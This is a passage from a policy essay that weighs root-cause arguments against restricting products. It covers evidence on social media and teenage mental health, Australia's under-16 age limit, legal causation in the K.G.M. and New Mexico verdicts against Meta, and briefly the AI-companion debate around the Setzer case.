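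Restricting a harmful technology and treating the root cause can compete for the same money. Indonesia spent about $716 million on its cash program through 2014, and a health ministry with that much to spend would have to choose between the two.

### When the argument is a good reason not to restrict

A root-cause argument gives a good reason to reject a restriction in these circumstances:

- The product adds little or nothing to the harm. Good studies should have looked for an effect and been large enough to find one, as with violent games and violent crime.
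- Enough users have a lasting need and a substitute within reach that is as dangerous or worse. This counts against the particular rule, and a different one, such as an earlier limit on marketing, may still be worthwhile.
- A specific deeper remedy has prevented more harm for the same money, and the restriction would take money, time or votes away from it.
- A deeper remedy has already reduced the harm so far that what the restriction could still prevent no longer justifies its cost to people who use the product safely.

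## Checking whether the product causes harm at all: social media

Some psychologists think adults blame social media, as they blamed violent video games, for young people's troubles that have other causes. If these psychologists are right, the root-cause argument is a good reason to reject an age limit, whatever the companies' motives for repeating it. Many of these psychologists have no stake in the companies, so their claims are worth checking against the evidence.

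### Haidt's case and Odgers's reply

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media were causing an epidemic of mental illness among young people. In his account, teenagers moved their social lives onto their phones in the early 2010s, lost sleep and time with friends, and became more anxious and depressed within a few years.

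Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in *The great rewiring* (2024). She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt suggests and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Where studies found a link over time, she thought it showed that teenagers who already had mental health problems used the platforms more, or differently. She added that blaming social media might distract people from "the real causes" of the crisis.

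This is a root-cause argument, but Odgers did not use it to reject regulation altogether. In the same review, she wrote that the platforms need considerable reform and called many of Haidt's proposals reasonable, including stricter content moderation and designs that take users' ages into account. She objected to age limits and phone bans because she thought they were likely to fail or even backfire.

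*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, distinguishes whether social media is safe for teenagers now from whether it caused the rise in distress during the 2010s, two questions that are often confused in the debate. A road can be dangerous today even if it had nothing to do with last decade's rise in accidents, so the case for a rule depends mainly on the first question. Haidt and Rausch complain that executives avoid that question by pointing to doubts about the second. That would be deflection, but Haidt's critics had good reason to discuss the second question, because he answered it in the subtitle of his book.

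### Other explanations for the rise

Any explanation has to account for a change that happened in many countries at about the same time. Haidt and Rausch cite PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction in the survey fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school increased in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018.

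Economic strain is one possible cause of young people's distress. Unemployment was falling in most rich countries by 2015, the opposite of what this explanation predicts, but the 2008 financial crisis could have had a delayed effect on children whose families never recovered. If so, distress should have risen most in the countries the crisis hit hardest. Australia largely escaped the recession, yet it is among the countries where young people's wellbeing has fallen most. Family breakdown fits the American timing badly, since divorce there had been declining for decades.

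Academic pressure is harder to assess. South Korea, which is famous for its exams, was the one country where life satisfaction rose, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, which depends on whether pressure increased rather than how high it was. Someone who favors it would need to show that pressure jumped in the early 2010s in dozens of school systems with different exams and curricula.

Changes in diagnosis and screening could account for part of the increase in official figures. If doctors ask more girls about depression, or hospitals record self-harm more carefully, the numbers go up even if girls feel no different. American screening advice and hospital diagnostic codes both changed during the 2010s. Neither change affects how 15-year-olds answer a PISA questionnaire, but a greater willingness to admit unhappiness might.

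Social media fits the timing better than any of these, but it fits the differences between countries less well. The University of Oxford (2026) reports that young people's wellbeing has fallen most in English-speaking countries, although social media use there is similar to use elsewhere. The Happier Lives Institute (2026) notes that heavier use in the United States seems to explain only a small part of the difference between American and British wellbeing. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, found that in 85 of 136 countries, people under 25 were happier than in 2006–2010. Odgers cites a study of 72 countries that found no consistent relationship between wellbeing and the spread of social media.

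A similar comparison counted against mental illness as the explanation for America's gun deaths, so it should count here against social media as the only explanation for teenage distress. Social media could still contribute to that distress, and do more harm when some other factor is present, though nobody has established what that factor might be. The World Happiness Report (2026) suggests one possibility, a weak sense of belonging at school. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as that from moving from heavy to light social media use. Across 47 countries, it is six times as large. However, unhappiness may itself make girls feel they don't belong, and a larger effect of belonging would not make the effect of social media any smaller.

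Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who has also defended video games, doubts that the trend needs a special explanation. In *The Kids Are All Right Online* (2026), he warns that graphs often show a conveniently short run of years and that mental health rises and falls without any known cause. This is a fair warning about every explanation above. A post on the blog Replication Index goes further and calls social media "at best only a small piece of the puzzle", though its author admits to not having the scientific answer. But it is hard to know that social media's role is small without knowing something about the other causes.

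### How large the association is

Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies in 2022 and found almost no correlation between social media use and overall wellbeing (0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Haidt and Rausch point out that Hancock's team also found correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. The overall measure included social wellbeing, which may improve when people are in touch with friends, so gains there could have offset losses in mental health.

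The link between social media use and depression can sound trivial or alarming, depending on the statistic used. A correlation of 0.13 means that social media use accounts statistically for less than 2 percent of the variation in depression. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour.

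These results are compatible. Suppose that depression means scoring in the worst 10 percent on a questionnaire, and that both use and symptoms follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.13, about 13 percent of the quarter of teenagers who use social media most would be depressed, compared with about 7 percent of the quarter who use it least. The correlation is small because most differences in depression come from other things, but the heaviest users have nearly double the risk of the lightest users. Much of the dispute about whether the association is "small" comes from describing it either as a correlation or as a difference in risk.

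In the British study, the association was stronger for girls. Girls who were heavy users were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as light users, which is similar to the ratio for girls who slept less than seven hours a night (2.45). The ratio for poverty was 1.22 among adolescents. About a quarter of the girls were heavy users. If their use caused the whole difference, cutting it to the level of light users would prevent at most about 29 percent of depression among girls of that age. If the difference exists only because depressed girls spend more time online, cutting their use would prevent none.

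Studies that follow the same teenagers over time can help separate these possibilities. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. In data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American project, increases in use came before increases in depression, while earlier symptoms did not predict later use. Odgers cites the same project as finding no drastic changes associated with digital technology, and these findings could both be true. Haidt and Rausch say the three studies Odgers cited for the reverse explanation don't support it, although they accept that some research finds effects in both directions.

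The order of events doesn't prove cause. A teenager whose parents begin to fight might first retreat to a phone and then become depressed, even if the phone does no harm. Selective reading adds to the disagreement about harm. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that they shared less than 1 percent of their sources.

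### When social media arrived

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not have it yet. A national trend would have affected both groups, so it would not explain a difference between them. Symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook arrived, and Braghieri and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that students were comparing themselves unfavorably with others.

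This is better evidence than a correlation because students didn't choose when their college got Facebook. But the most selective colleges tended to get it early, so the comparison is valid only if mental health would otherwise have followed similar trends at colleges that got it early and those that got it late. The students were also adults using a website on a computer, years before short videos and constant phone notifications, so TikTok might affect a 13-year-old more, less or differently.

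Researchers have also studied the spread of fast internet connections, which made it easier to load photos and videos. Haidt and Rausch describe studies from four countries that found worse mental health, especially among young women and girls. People in Germany reported worse mental health, hospitals in Italy diagnosed more mental disorders, diagnoses rose among adolescents in Spain, and suicides increased in the United States. A study of England found the strongest effects among teenagers who were online for more than five hours a day.

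But fast internet brings games, pornography, streaming and online shopping as well as social media, so these studies can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result: wellbeing improved and suicides fell as broadband spread in the United States from 2000 to 2008. Its researchers attributed the improvement mainly to more jobs and less poverty. Those years also came before most teenagers had social media on a phone.

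### When people leave

Researchers can randomly assign some people to give up social media and see whether they feel better than people who keep using it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections. In a study published in 2025, researchers paid users to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 presidential election. In both studies, the people who stopped felt slightly better on average.

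The larger body of experiments has found similar results. Researchers usually give the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Haidt and Rausch rely on an analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28, and raised wellbeing by 0.22. One trial randomly assigned 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25 either to use social media for no more than an hour a day for three weeks or to carry on as usual. Those who cut back became less depressed and anxious than the others, and slept better.

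Ferguson analysed 27 studies and got a smaller average of 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Other researchers then split Ferguson's data by length of break. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175), perhaps from something like withdrawal, while longer ones made them feel better (0.156). The difference is plausible, but they chose the split after Ferguson had published, when it is easier to find a pattern that suits one side.

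Another weakness of all these trials is that people who give up social media know they have done so, and many expect to feel better. This also applies to Meta's own 2020 experiment, in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work and dismissed the result as tainted by media coverage of the company. That objection may have some merit, but if Meta believed it, the company could have run a better experiment.

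Whether such effects are small depends partly on how many people they reach. Haidt and Rausch use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7 percent of people score that low. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would fall by about a third, to about 5 percent. This assumes that people near the threshold benefit as much as everyone else and that the benefit lasts, which short trials with young adults can't establish. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* describes a similar argument from the Happier Lives Institute. The institute accepts that many scholars would call an effect of 0.09 standard deviations trivial, but thinks it could add up to substantial harm across millions of users.

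The trials may also miss effects on whole groups. A girl who quits Instagram by herself still has friends who make their plans there. In a 2023 study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked them to suppose that most other students on their campus would leave too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would pay for everyone to leave together. If trials miss such group effects, a rule that covers everyone could help more than they suggest. It could also do harm that a trial would miss, for instance to isolated teenagers whose only supportive friends are online.

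### Australia's age limit

Australia began testing such a rule on December 10, 2025. Platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube must take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties.

Platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the time of the regulator's first major report, according to Social Media Today. Meta alone blocked 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* explains that these figures don't show how many children left, because one child can hold several accounts and open new ones.

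Surveys give a better idea. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the law took effect and again about three months afterward. The table shows some results from its report, *Early days, early insights* (2026).

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
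| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Reddit, which is restricted | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used Pinterest, which was not on the restricted list | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Thought children without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Had parents who didn't know about their recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children who kept an account didn't need a sophisticated workaround. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18 percent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 percent had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. The eSafety Commissioner blames the platforms for children keeping their accounts, and the answers mostly support that, although giving a false birth date is also a form of evasion.

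An independent study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 found much the same. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds that between 15 and 19 percent of adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9 and 29 percent had used someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. This contrast is weak evidence that the law had some effect.

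Some children moved to other services. Besides the rise in Pinterest and Reddit use, children used messaging apps and online games more often. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no noticeable increase in the number using AI chatbots. The second survey took place at a different time of year, so some of these changes may be seasonal.

The regulator found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing, but this does not yet show that the age limit doesn't help. Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points. If all the children behind that drop had left social media completely and gained the 0.22 standard deviations seen in the trials, the average for all children would have risen by only about 0.02. The smallest significant change in any average score in the survey was 0.09, so the survey could not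 have detected a benefit of that size. Ferguson's claim that the ban had not worked as intended is therefore well supported, but these results provide little evidence about whether leaving social media would help.

The benefits might also appear first among children who are now too young to have joined. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that a later start may be protective, and that parents and schools may matter as much as restrictions. An age limit could delay that start, but it will take years to see whether it does.

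### Phones in schools

School phone bans are easier to enforce, but the evidence is mixed on whether they improve mental health. In Norway, the economist Sara Abrahamsson (2024) compared middle schools that banned smartphones at different times. After a ban, girls sought less help for psychological problems and got better grades, and bullying declined. In England, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared secondary schools with strict and permissive phone rules and found no difference in pupils' mental wellbeing. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less at school, but not less overall.

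The Norwegian design is stronger because it follows schools before and after a policy change, whereas the English schools may have differed in other ways. The English result still suggests that a ban might fail because pupils can make up the time at home. A school ban removes games and messages as well as social media, so better grades may come simply from fewer distractions in class.

### What an average can hide

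Social media can harm some people even if its average effect is near zero. If it made one teenager in ten worse off by half a standard deviation and another one in ten better off by the same amount, the average effect would be zero. Something like this may happen with body image. In an internal Meta study covering six countries, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22 percent said it improved their body image.

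Total hours are also a poor measure of some dangers. A stranger can blackmail a boy with intimate pictures after a ten-minute conversation. In a survey by Arturo Béjar, a former Instagram worker who became a whistleblower, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. An hour of scrolling at 2 a.m. may do more damage than an hour after school because it cuts into sleep. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 45 percent of American teenagers said social media hurt the amount of sleep they got. Platforms' algorithms can also recommend self-harm videos to the teenagers most at risk from them, who may be too few to affect a national average.

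The dispute between Haidt and Odgers is about depression and anxiety, so it largely doesn't apply to these harms. Loneliness may make a girl more likely to answer a stranger's message, but it doesn't explain why an app let the stranger send it.

Supporters of regulation can still exaggerate the numbers. Haidt and Rausch apply Béjar's 13 percent to 39 million American social media users aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million victims of unwanted advances a week. The correct product is about 5.1 million, and the rate came from Instagram users aged 13 to 15 around the world, so it may not hold for a 19-year-old on another app. Haidt and Rausch also estimate that more than ten million American adolescents suffer some harm each year. Many teenagers will have suffered more than one kind of harm, so adding the totals for each kind would count them more than once.

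### What this supports

Social media probably contributes to depression and anxiety in some teenagers, particularly girls who use it for many hours a day. The best evidence comes from the college study and the longer trials, because neither depends on who chose to use social media heavily. The average effect looks modest. It is still unclear whether social media caused most of the rise in distress during the 2010s, and the differences between countries suggest that other causes contributed.

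The case for rules about particular features is stronger than the case for an age limit. A platform can stop strangers from messaging children, turn off notifications at night and stop recommending self-harm videos before anyone settles what happened to teenagers in 2012. Odgers, for example, doubts Haidt's account of what happened but still supports platform reform.

An age limit also takes away whatever good the platforms do. Haidt and Rausch argue that children lose little by waiting until 16, and that wrongly declaring social media safe would be far worse. But in a Pew survey they cite, 52 percent of American teenagers said social media made them feel more accepted or supported through tough times. Haidt and Rausch consider such benefits irrelevant to whether the product is safe. That may be fair, but a government deciding on a ban has to count them. Australia's regulator planned its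 12-month survey for November and December 2026, which will test the age limit better if far fewer children under 16 still have accounts by then.

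## Deciding who is responsible when there are many causes

Coal gas contributed to thousands of British suicides, but few people would say that the gas companies had wronged those who died. A causal finding is about what would have happened without the product. Before holding the maker responsible, we also need to know whether it did something wrong, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and who else could have prevented the harm. Courts have long dealt with defendants who point to other causes, and they have rules for deciding such cases.

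### How courts treat other causes

The basic test is but-for causation, under which the defendant's conduct is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a pharmacist fills a bottle with the wrong pills. If the patient takes one and it makes her ill, the mistake is a but-for cause of the illness. If she has a stroke before opening the bottle, the mistake isn't a cause of the stroke, however careless the pharmacist was.

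The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. If two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a barn, each can truthfully say that the barn would have burned anyway. To avoid excusing both, courts ask whether each fire was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed more than trivially to the harm. California also uses the substantial-factor test in ordinary cases, but its standard jury instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. In those cases, the two tests mostly give the same answer.

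A superseding cause is a later event so independent and hard to foresee that it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. A builder who leaves a trench unfenced is liable if a pedestrian stumbles into it, but perhaps not if someone deliberately throws another person in. It is harder for a landlord who ignores a broken lock to shift responsibility to a burglar, because locks are meant to keep burglars out.

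A defendant is also liable for the full injury they cause, even if the victim was unusually fragile. If a cyclist carelessly knocks over a man with brittle bones, the cyclist must pay for the broken hip, even though most people would only have had a bruise. But if the man already had a limp, the cyclist pays only for making it worse.

Many courts divide damages by fault. Suppose a speeding driver hits a pedestrian who was looking at a phone, and the injuries cost $100,000. If the jury puts 80 percent of the fault on the driver, the driver pays $80,000 in most states. These percentages must add up to 100 because they divide a fixed sum of money, whereas the shares of harm attributable to each of several causes can add up to more than 100 percent.

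A deeper cause comes before the person's contact with the product, so it can't be a superseding cause. A company that blames a plaintiff's childhood has to argue that she would have suffered the same harm without the product, or that it should pay only for making her condition worse.

### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The first trial over social media addiction tested these rules in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley, whom court documents call K.G.M. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told jurors she was on social media "all day long" as a child (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). She said comparing herself with others and using beauty filters led to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. TikTok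 and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

The defense emphasized her family, citing verbal and physical abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was three, domestic violence that she denied witnessing, and her fear that her sister would commit suicide, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her troubles. Google relied less on her medical history and argued that YouTube resembles television and that she had watched YouTube Shorts, an endless feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average. This defense is more direct because it concerns what the product could have done to her. But Shorts began in 2020, when she was about 14, so the figure leaves out her earlier years on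 YouTube.

The jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, even if the apps were not the only cause of her troubles, or the main one. The judge also told them to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw, because a 1996 federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The case was therefore about features such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll. In practice it is hard to separate a feed from its contents, because people scroll to see the contents.

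Jurors answered yes to all seven questions about Meta on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). They found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realize it. Jurors concluded that Meta did not adequately warn users, although a reasonable company would have, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm.

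The jury split 10 to 2 on negligence and harm, and 9 to 3 on damages and how to divide them. California requires nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case, so one more dissenter would have blocked the award. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 percent of each to Meta and 30 percent to Google, or $4.2 million and $1.8 million in total.

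The 70/30 split sets each company's share of the damages. It doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70 percent of her depression. Two jurors said afterward that they had reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn, while considering what Kaley had been through and the kind of job she can hold now. This method gives a rough value for her injury but doesn't measure how much of it came from the apps.

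Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can tie it to one app. The jurors could have accepted that it is complex and still reached the same verdict, because a complex harm can be linked to one app, several other apps and a violent home.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

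### Why one verdict doesn't prove a wider effect

The verdict is about one woman, K.G.M. Ten jurors thought it more likely than not that negligence had contributed to her harm, but they had no comparison group, and another jury might have weighed the same evidence differently. She could be typical of heavy users or one of a few whom the apps harmed badly. Meta's lawyer also stressed at trial that the case concerned a single plaintiff. Her case was a bellwether, a test case meant to help the two sides resolve the rest (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). Lawyers can learn from it how jurors react to the evidence, which affects what thousands of other claims are worth.

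Evidence about a population doesn't settle an individual case either. Suppose heavy users of an app are *r* times as likely to be depressed as light users, and the app causes the whole difference. The chance that a particular heavy user's depression would not have happened without the heavy use is then (*r* − 1)/*r*, which is more than half only if *r* is above 2. For the girls in the British study of 14-year-olds, *r* was 2.65 and the chance would be 62 percent. If *r* were 1.5, it would be 33 percent, and a plaintiff with no other evidence should lose. Yet a third of the depression among heavy users would still be due to the app, which might be a good reason for a rule. (The formula also leaves out people who would have become depressed anyway but whom the app made worse.)

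### New Mexico and the later cases

A jury in Santa Fe reached a different kind of verdict against Meta on March 24, 2026, the day before the Los Angeles jury's. New Mexico had accused the company of misleading people about the safety of its platforms. The jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). To count the violations, jurors estimated how many people under 18 used the platform but would have stayed away if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. The count therefore measures the reach of the deception rather than how many children became ill.

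Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered illness in a second phase, without a jury, and ruled in August. He accepted that abuse, neglect, violence and poor neighborhoods put the state's children at risk, and that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share responsibility for the harms of social media. He still found that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares. He drew on New Mexico's standard jury instruction, under which a cause "need not be the only explanation" for a harm. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that Biedscheid also extended to a whole state the rule that defendants must take their victims as they find them. New Mexico's teenagers may face more threats to their mental health than teenagers elsewhere, but in his view this does not excuse a company that adds to them.

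Unlike the Los Angeles verdict, this ruling makes a claim about a population. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, estimated that 21 percent of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The share was 26 percent for symptoms of depression. Ward also estimated that the children who would not have had a concern without social media made up one in ten of the age group. This implies that nearly half of the age group had some "concern", so the category must be broad.

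Ward reviewed other research and adjusted for the confounders in a 2023 student survey, but a one-time survey can't show whether the unhappiness or the heavy use came first. The estimates also cover all social media, so Meta's share is presumably smaller. Biedscheid wrote that harm was a highly probable result of Meta's design even without the percentages. Three of Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and noted that none of them regularly treats patients. Their lack of regular clinical work should count for little, since a doctor who treats a depressed girl can't see how she would have been without Instagram.

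Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The order requires the product's maker to pay for mental health care, which people who make root-cause arguments often recommend instead of action against the product. Meta said it would appeal.

Later cases have mostly ended in settlements. The next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial reached jury selection in October 2026. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and Snap, the last defendant, settled a few days later, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). In August, Meta had agreed to pay 48 states up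 to $18 billion over ten years, ending a federal trial in its second week, as Ortutay, Chan and Huamani reported in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*.

These settlements are weak evidence about causation. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won.

### When other causes or other people defeat a claim

The two teenagers who sued McDonald's over their obesity in 2002, Ashley Pelman and Jazlyn Bradley, did much worse in court than K.G.M. Judge Robert Sweet dismissed their suit the next year. He reasoned that people know, or should know, that eating a lot of fast food is unhealthy, and that the complaint did not address other possible causes such as heredity, the rest of their diet and lack of exercise. In 2005 an appeals court revived the claims about deceptive advertising, holding that the plaintiffs did not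 have to answer questions about their diet and exercise before gathering evidence. But in 2010 Sweet refused to let them sue on behalf of other young customers, largely because the court would have had to examine each child's diet and health separately. The case ended soon afterward.

Nobody showed that McDonald's food had played no part in the girls' obesity. The other causes mattered because they made the claim hard to plead and even harder to bring on behalf of a large group. K.G.M. sued alone, and jurors could examine her medical records in detail. Sweet also thought the risks of overeating were common knowledge, while the Los Angeles jurors found that Instagram's users would not realize the danger.

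With guns, the other cause is usually a criminal. American cities began suing gun makers in the late 1990s, and Congress stopped most of these suits with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars civil suits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. In the act's findings, Congress objected to making an industry liable for "harm that is solely caused by others". This is a strong root-cause argument because, by saying "solely", Congress assumed that the industry did not contribute to the harm.

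One of the law's exceptions allows lawsuits against companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, if the violation helps cause the harm. Families of Sandy Hook victims used this exception to sue Remington over its marketing of the rifle used in the shooting, and Remington's insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022.

Mexico relied on the same exception when it sued Smith & Wesson and other American gun companies. It argued that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the court that Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale that the companies assisted, and that failing to stop rogue dealers is different from helping them. The justices did not decide whether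 the companies' conduct was too remote from the violence to be its legal cause. Mexico lost because its complaint did not meet the immunity law's requirements, so the ruling is not evidence that American guns contribute nothing to killings in Mexico.

### Whether the maker should bear the duty

The law can determine who pays for a harm without resolving who ought to pay. One reason to hold a maker responsible is that it could foresee the harm. Biedscheid's findings describe testimony about an internal Meta report from as early as 2018 that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". An internal presentation in 2022 reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. But foreseeability can't be enough by itself to make a maker responsible, since every car maker knows that some of its customers will crash.

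Control also matters, because a company can change a default for millions of children overnight, while a parent can change the settings only on their own child's phone. In another internal presentation, from 2020, Meta linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent on the app, so the company understood what notifications did. It also had a reason not to reduce them, because it makes money from the time people spend on the app. Many people think it fair that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the damage. Otherwise the injured pay, and the company has less reason to make its product safer.

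In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a design change costs a company $50,000 a year and prevents an average of four injuries a year, each worth $100,000. The company would be negligent not to make it. But if the change also annoys two million users, each of whom would pay 50 cents a year to avoid it, the full cost is $1.05 million a year, more than twice the $400,000 of harm it prevents.

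The effect on those two million users is a serious objection to imposing a duty on the maker. Most people who use Instagram, bet on football or own a rifle harm nobody, and a restriction takes something from all of them. Biedscheid acknowledged that Meta's platforms connect families, help small businesses and give isolated people somewhere to turn. Damages are fairer to these users than a ban because the product stays available and the company pays, although it may pass some of the cost on to them.

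Personal choice is a good argument for leaving adults alone when they understand a risk. It is weaker for a nine-year-old, and weaker still if the product makes it harder to stop. K.G.M. testified that being away from social media felt worse than the bullying she experienced there, so she kept scrolling.

Parents also have a duty, and K.G.M. could not have used Instagram at nine if an adult had taken the phone away. But the companies' account of her childhood undermines this argument. If her home was as abusive as they said, she could not rely on a parent to protect her, and a rule that depends on careful parents works worst for children in that position.

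One party's responsibility for a harm need not reduce another's. A parent who hits a child is no less guilty because an app also did harm. The case for a maker's duty is strongest when the users are children, the danger is hidden and the fix is cheap, and weakest when adults know the risk and the only fix would spoil the product for everyone else.

### A court's question and a regulator's

A court decides whether a defendant wronged a plaintiff, while a regulator has to predict whether a rule will reduce harm without unacceptable drawbacks. These questions can have different answers. Replacing coal gas saved lives, although nobody had to prove that the gas companies were at fault. Purdue Pharma was at fault for misleading people about OxyContin, but making the pill harder to abuse did not reduce overdose deaths, because people switched to heroin.

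A regulator therefore has to consider substitution across a whole population, while a jury considers only what would have happened to one person. A regulator can also act on a risk too small for any individual plaintiff to win a case over. It can test a rule in one area and change the rule if it fails, whereas a jury must decide on the evidence the two sides bring and can't wait for a better study.

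The New Mexico judge had to do some of both jobs, because an order to end a public nuisance governs future conduct. Biedscheid limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, about three hours a day, and ordered Meta to silence most of their notifications overnight and during school hours. But according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he didn't restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations, because Meta's competitors use them too and he thought restricting only Meta would harm the company unfairly. Teenagers might also have moved to TikTok. A legislature could apply one rule to every platform, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that Biedscheid pointed to addictive feeds as a matter for lawmakers.

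## Judging the argument about AI companions

Governments are writing rules for AI companions before researchers know much about how the products affect people. Companions may also relieve the loneliness that their defenders name as the deeper cause, whereas guns don't treat mental illness and betting machines don't pay off debts. If companions do relieve loneliness, a ban could make it worse.

### The argument in four versions

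The essay in The Stanford Review calls Sewell Setzer's chatbot a symptom of loneliness, but its own account of his life fits that claim poorly. As Setzer spent more time with the chatbot, he spent less with friends and family, and he stopped playing the video game Fortnite with friends. A lonely boy might withdraw like this even without a chatbot, but he might also withdraw because the chatbot was making him lonelier. The essay is right that AI regulation can't rebuild families and communities, but a rule on how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers can still be worth having.

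No jury heard these arguments in the Setzer case. Character.AI's early defense relied mainly on free speech. In January 2026, the company and Google, which Setzer's mother had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

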